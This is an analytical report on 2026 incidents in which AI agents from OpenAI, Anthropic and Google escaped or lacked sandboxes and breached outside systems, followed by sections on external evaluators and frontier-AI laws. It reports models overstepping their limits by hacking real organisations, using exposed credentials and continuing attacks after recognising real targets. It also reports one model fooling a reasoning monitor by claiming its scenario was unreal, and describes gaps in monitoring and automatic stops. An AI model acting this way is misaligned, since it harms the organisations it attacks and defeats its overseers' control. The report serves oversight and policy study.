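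When OpenAI did notify the agency, it emailed a mailbox that the public uses to report security flaws. This was a poor way to report that its own agent had broken into a government system, though it is a normal route for a researcher who has spotted a weakness. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, staff needed until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government was therefore responsible for part of the delay in the last 14 days. Part of that time was also spent on repairs, which are a good reason to wait before telling the public.

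The companies disclosed what had happened much faster in the other two well-documented cases. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence connecting the two investigations. Three days after identifying its first three breaches, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, and it told the public three days after that. Google took longer, acknowledging on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during safety tests in May, 110 to 140 days earlier.

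### What went wrong in each case

People often call all of these incidents escapes, but they had different causes and need different remedies.

| Incident | The barrier | Detection | Telling those affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | In place, but it failed | Late | Prompt once OpenAI knew |
| Anthropic's four breaches | Set up wrongly | Late | Prompt for the first three |
| Medicare portal | The agent was online on purpose | Late | Late |
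| Outside chatbot | Set up wrongly | Fast, but the automatic stop failed | Unclear |

In the Hugging Face incident, the main problem was failed technology. OpenAI's models got out of the isolated environment it had built, so it needed more and stronger barriers. But the June alert shows that the technology partly worked. A tool detected the activity, but the people who investigated it made the wrong decision, which a stronger sandbox would not have corrected.

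Anthropic's breaches began with a misconfiguration. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment had live internet access that neither knew about, so there was no barrier for the models to break through. Anthropic therefore argued in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

Anthropic later took much of that back after studying the transcripts more closely. It concluded that its models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. A misconfiguration let the models reach real companies, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued an attack after recognising that its target was real.

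The Medicare agent was meant to have internet access because its task was to find information online. OpenAI relied on the model to respect other people's restrictions, but the model did not. OpenAI's main failures in this case were in alignment, detection and the speed of notification.

OpenAI upgraded its defences after the July breach, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades proved insufficient. On 20 September a configuration error let the model reach the internet. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access. OpenAI had also been penalising this kind of behaviour in training, and the model did it anyway. The company decided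 not to resume training that model.

### The filters that did not run

Another failure involved a safeguard against misuse by people. In May 2025, Anthropic released the first models with classifiers to guard against help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover conversations on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The system did not record suspicious conversations there either, so nobody was alerted to the gap.

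The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access with the filters off and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the users. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report on 14 August, about four months after the gap closed.

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

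This is reassuring, but the company checked its own records with its own model, and staff read fewer than 100 conversations. Anthropic also concluded that it probably has other problems of this kind that it doesn't know about. It corrected its February risk report, which had overlooked these platforms, and now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

In April an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, which was open to them for about two weeks without biology filters. Anthropic was again slow to detect the problem but quick to respond, cutting off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. This may be the unauthorised use of Mythos mentioned earlier, though The Next Web does not connect it to Project Glasswing.

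### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 4 August 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cybersecurity tests. They occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent.

Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in these tests, explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The 8 percent therefore measures how often a model oversteps its instructions when little else is holding it back, not how often a sandbox fails. The figure has an advantage over most others in this section because the developer did not produce it.

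### Signs of improvement

OpenAI has become much faster at noticing when agents reach the internet. In July, the alert that led the company to the agents came 11 days after they got online. In September, the alert came within 15 minutes.

Stopping the model took much longer. The run failed to end automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The model may therefore have run for about two and three-quarter hours after it got online. It did no known harm in that time, but the agents at Hugging Face did much of their damage in 13 hours, and a faster model would need less time. OpenAI has since added the central stop control and the automatic stop described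 earlier.

OpenAI's other main evidence is its replay of the July incident. According to Business Today, the new monitoring raised an alert in the replay more than 30 hours before the point of the Hugging Face breach.

Two things weaken the replay as evidence. First, OpenAI designed the new system after studying this incident, so the system may catch it more easily than it would catch others. A better test would use incidents the designers knew nothing about. Second, an early alert helps only if somebody acts on it, which a replay cannot test. OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, though its newer rule on pausing should make that less likely in future.

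Anthropic has run similar checks on its own incidents, with mixed results. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. Another set of classifiers, which limits what Claude can do unsupervised in coding products, would have blocked two. But a slower monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this unfavourable result.

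Newer models also seem to behave better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Anthropic puts the rate of this kind of harmful behaviour at about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large reduction, but the rate is still too high to run these models safely without a sandbox. Anthropic also warns that the newer models said they believed the situation was simulated, so they might act differently in a real one.

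| Result | Who measured it | Independent confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert within 15 minutes in September | OpenAI | None known |
| Alert 30 hours before the breach, in a replay | OpenAI | None known |
| Live monitors catch Anthropic's incidents | Anthropic | None known |
| Harmful behaviour down from 80 to 30 percent | Anthropic | None known |
| Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | UK AI Security Institute | The institute is itself independent of the developer |

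Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed how the models behaved in the July incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June. In their separate review, the two groups found weaknesses whose repair they have not verified, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of OpenAI's monitoring.

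### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

We can't calculate how often containment fails, because we have neither a complete count of failures nor a count of the occasions when a failure was possible.

Companies are finding more failures as they search. On 28 July OpenAI described a "small number" of cases, beyond the breach itself, in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The two disclosures don't cover quite the same kind of incident, but most of the 100 organisations do not appear in any public list of incidents. Fortune also reported in a September headline that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Searches can find only incidents that are in the records and that the search method recognises, as Anthropic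 learned when its first review missed the January breach.

The number of occasions is just as hard to pin down. Anthropic's first search found six runs with breaches among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the fourth breach and the wider search, the count was seven runs in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts, many of them from work in which a breach was far less likely, not because containment improved that much. The rate in the British tests was one run in 12, because they used a model with internet access and fewer safeguards on tasks that involved hacking.

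Small changes in conditions can also greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT. A failure rate from stripped-down tests would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to ordinary ChatGPT users, and data from ordinary use would be a very poor guide to the next round of tests on an unreleased model.

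Comparing companies by the number of incidents they have disclosed would be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed the most, but they have also described the largest searches for incidents. A developer that has disclosed none may have contained its models well, or it may not have searched its records.

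## What can outsiders find out?

Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them. Outsiders depend on five channels to learn what happens inside those companies, and the companies control some channels much more tightly than others.

| Channel | Who chooses the question? | Who sees the evidence? | Who may publish? | What can the developer remove? |
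| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card | The developer | The developer | The developer | Anything the law doesn't require |
| Risk report | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | The developer, and some reviewers | Sensitive passages, though reviewers may see them |
| Commissioned test | The tester, within an agreed scope | The tester, as far as the developer allows | The tester, with the developer's approval | Confidential information and alleged errors |
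| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, sometimes within agreed limits | The evaluator, with much wider access | The evaluator, in the best cases without approval | Agreed kinds of confidential information |
| Employee | The employee | The employee, as far as the job allows | Nobody without permission, unless the law protects the disclosure | Nothing once it is out, but it can dismiss the employee |

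### The developer's own account

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the tests it ran and the results. The developer picks the tests and judges the results. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that neither model in an update to GPT-5.6 reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it chose their safeguards on that basis. Anyone who doubted the finding could challenge it only with the evidence OpenAI had chosen to include.

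Developers sometimes give outsiders little evidence. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores how much the company discloses, gives it zero for information on how it acquired the training data for two older models, o3 and o4-mini. In the models' system card, OpenAI said only that the data came from the public internet, partners, users, and its own trainers and researchers.

System cards also tend to come out when a model does, which is too late for anyone worried about internal deployment. Risk reports are more useful here, since Anthropic's cover unreleased models such as Model 2. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports since October 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers knew what the public version left out.

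METR has been willing to disagree in public. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was criticising the argument, not finding that the models were dangerous. Still, someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that a well-informed reviewer found it unconvincing.

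However, the reviews are slow. Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. METR published reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks later. By then Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### Tests that the developer commissions

Some outside organisations test the models directly, usually shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one such test, in which Apollo checked GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

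OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms on which outsiders test its models. Testers apply their own methods, and OpenAI may give them early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or access to the model's chain of thought. They sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's approval before publishing. OpenAI reviews what they plan to publish to protect confidential information and check the facts.

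OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which are stricter than that summary suggests. Anything a tester creates or discovers by using a model is confidential if the model is still unreleased on the planned publication date. If a test alarms OpenAI so much that it cancels the release, the result therefore stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to publish it. This gives testers the least freedom to publish their most important findings. OpenAI might well agree to publication in such a case, and it has let METR, Apollo and the testing company Irregular publish their own reports on its models.

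Sometimes OpenAI asks outsiders to check its methods instead. When it released gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. Few outsiders had the resources to run that experiment themselves, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. This is good practice because readers can see where the company and its reviewers disagreed.

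Even a tester who is free to publish everything may not learn enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise test results beyond the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The problem is worse when models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to what happens inside the model.

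METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows what outsiders can find out with wider access. The study used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. It published this conclusion before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

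### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow and provide "employee-like access".

OpenAI had tried something similar on a small scale that summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks to test its monitoring. The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found the weaknesses mentioned earlier but had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not disclose without permission what OpenAI had removed, so readers couldn't tell whether the cuts were important.

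Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in defined categories, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

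News reports differ on how customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture are handled. CNA lists them as grounds for redaction, while NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes them as off limits. The difference matters because an evaluator can consider redacted material when reaching a conclusion, but not material it never sees. A source told Reuters that information a company considers vital intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

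Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

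OpenAI's programme, which has four assessors, followed on 16 November in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments". METR can set its own priorities within the training run it will examine, while Apollo will test a fixed set of claims. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's initial training. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

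*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. They are the clearest comparison with METR's terms at Anthropic. Both evaluators have six people, but they differ a lot in how much freedom they have.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims, over four months |
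| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Selected models, data and records relevant to the claims |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to treat METR like colleagues | Those OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports with independent conclusions, but limits on using what staff say |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
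| Explaining redactions | METR can describe and dispute them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a similar rule for access, under which OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but not because it looks bad. These protections are valuable, although Apollo may find it hard to prove why OpenAI withheld something.

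The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI gives formal confirmation, which the agreement calls an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, and the records Apollo can see don't show whether this is true. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in people's memories.

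### Access to claims or access to a company

Apollo prefers to organise its work around specific claims. Apollo Research describes its principles for embedded evaluations, published on 30 September, as centred on "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
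3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A small team can make progress on questions this precise, and a reader can check whether the team answered them. Such questions also fit easily into a safety case. Apollo adds that an independent group can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing the developer's secrets. The same group could then use its expertise at several companies.

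The disadvantage of limiting an evaluator to specific claims is that the evaluator may have neither the time nor the permission to investigate other problems. The monitoring gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was in an area that no one at the company was checking. An evaluator with general access might find a gap like that by chance, but one limited to four claims about subversion probably wouldn't.

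This is also the main objection to OpenAI's programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have "very narrow scopes", that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee with a serious concern may want to talk to Apollo because they don't want OpenAI involved.

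OpenAI describes the access as deep and says it covers some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. He welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but thought the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

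The critics are right about the pledge, because someone who needs permission to talk to most colleagues and can't use Slack does not have employee-like access. But OpenAI's programme is an improvement on testing a nearly finished model. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* notes that earlier audits usually took place just before release, which left little chance to examine training or internal use. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

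### Employees who speak out

Employees know things that an outside evaluator may never think to ask about, but they also have more to lose. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

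OpenAI said that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They gave no further details, saying that they generally keep employment matters private.

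The employees dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. According to their letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

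Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work with outsiders, especially if the job requires constantly judging what to share. By refusing to give details, OpenAI may protect the former employees' privacy as well as its own interests, but it also prevents anyone from checking its explanation.

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, among others. These bodies are supposed to receive bad news about safety, but OpenAI's public reply came from its research leaders. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR the following month. They also worried that the company would retreat from embedded evaluation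 as Altman had described it, and that worry looks better founded. After the November announcement, Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise".

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. That June, current and former employees published an open letter saying that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that they also complained about the lack of whistleblower protection, which is a matter for the law rather than company policy.

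The October dismissals could affect evaluators too. An embedded evaluator relies on staff to explain records and point out what is missing. Wang said the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. If staff believe this, they may say less to evaluators, even when OpenAI has approved the conversation.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

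An assessor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results, but an assessor could still worry about getting the next contract.

METR avoids most of this problem. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI office, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its founder, Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR no longer takes donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which it once accepted within limits. METR does use large amounts of free model access from the companies, and discloses this. Barnes also noted that the salaries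 AI companies offer make it harder for METR to recruit.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm and the first embedded evaluator it named, raises more obvious questions. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture seems not to meet that standard. So far Anthropic has given its fullest access to METR, which takes no money from Anthropic.

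Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

Even when an evaluator has independent funding, the developer still chooses it and can decline to invite it back. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers that AI auditors face (Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024)). A developer could retaliate against an embedded evaluator simply by not renewing its contract.

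Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some control over outside evaluations. An evaluator that works with several rivals could leak one's secrets to another, even by accident, and may be easier to attack than the developer. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify strict security and narrow redactions, but not letting a developer approve the evaluator's conclusions.

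### What can six people cover?

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further breaches. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 670 years to read them all. Evaluators therefore have to read a sample or use AI to read the transcripts. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that these AI tools make mistakes and need evaluation themselves. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach relied on agents to find harmful actions in the records, and acknowledged that this method had limitations and biases.

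Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because bank examiners have teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of this size to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

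Six people could learn a great deal by asking well-chosen questions, though Krell is right if an audit means checking everything. They could reconstruct one incident from start to finish, check whether staff followed up a sample of alerts, or compare a risk report with the records behind it. The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring found weaknesses in three weeks. A small team can't show that there are no other problems, so a developer shouldn't present a favourable report as proof that there are none.

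### An evaluator can publish but not stop a model

Embedded evaluators meet several parts of Bovens's definition of accountability. They can question the company, examine its explanations and judge it publicly. A damning report could also hurt the company's reputation, which Bovens counts as a consequence. METR can do all of this fairly freely at Anthropic, while Apollo works within tighter limits at OpenAI.

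A developer's obligation to explain itself to an outside evaluator comes from an agreement the developer chose to make. An evaluator can't compel it to admit a team, answer questions beyond that agreement or act on the findings. When METR judged that Anthropic's February report didn't support its conclusion, METR had no power to make Anthropic restrict a model or produce a better argument. Unlike METR, the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison work for regulators that can give orders. Voters also can't remove METR or change its instructions.

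*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes this objection further, arguing that evaluations make sense only where regulations require action on worrying results, and that they draw effort away from getting such regulations passed. The first claim is too strong. OpenAI has changed its methods and repaired safeguards after hearing from outsiders, without any regulator ordering it to. The second is hard to test, but evaluators have at least taken their findings to legislators. METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified before the US Senate in September. Detailed evidence from inside the companies would help senators decide what binding rules to write for developers.

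## What does the law require?

Evaluators work inside AI companies by agreement, but the law now imposes some duties on those companies. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act covers them too. All four laws require the largest developers to write down how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents to a public body. Only the EU law expressly allows that body to have a model taken off the market.

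The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in November that federal bills on audits and incident reports had yet to become law.

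The three state laws cover much the same companies. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold for its strictest rules is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the states' threshold, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

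| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers internal use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, but untested |
| What the public gets | Safety framework, and a report on each released model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit | A summary of the training data |
| What the government gets | Summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | The same | Safety framework, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market |
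| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | The Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
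| Power to stop a model | None stated | None stated | None stated | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois fines come from the version of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

### Rules that the companies write

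Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise. If its framework doesn't set a level of risk at which it must stop work, continuing that work doesn't break the law.

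The company can also change the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. In February, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevents a developer from doing so. The law may not have applied to that pledge, because Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework it uses for legal compliance.

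SB 53's ban on false statements may be more useful. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to blog posts and system cards as well as frameworks. A company that claimed to monitor all its most dangerous tests, knowing that it didn't, would be taking a legal risk.

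SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is small for a company of this size. It is about 0.1 percent of the cost of a frontier training run, which Delaney and Acharya estimate at close to $1 billion. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide turnover, and would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

The draft of SB 53 was stronger than the final law. The California Legislature's analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s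 SB 53* notes that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The objection about feasibility looks weaker now that OpenAI has built Control Room for its own research, but the objection about open-source development still applies to published weights.

### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California responds by letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose evidence about the risks, and having public bodies verify their claims. The evidence can then inform stricter rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, also calls mandatory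 transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could.

A year after SB 53 passed, verification is still the weaker half of this plan. The Carnegie report found that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also said the state must prepare for the possibility that AI takes over AI research entirely, which would happen first through internal deployment. Some basic questions remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

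The report's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. A member of the report's advisory group is now at OpenAI.

Outsiders can't yet judge the law by its results. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce anonymised reports on incidents. Before then, it can choose to pass individual reports to the Legislature and the governor.

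The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out whether companies were complying. It also quoted Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

### What counts as an incident

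A reporting deadline matters only if the event is reportable. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

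A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind doesn't include deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Read literally, this list leaves out the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt, even though a warning would be most useful right after a theft.

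The breach of Hugging Face may not qualify either. It injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Whether it fits the fourth category depends on whether the agents' conduct counts as deceiving OpenAI, and whether a test of hacking ability counts as designed to provoke it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, much as happened at Hugging Face.

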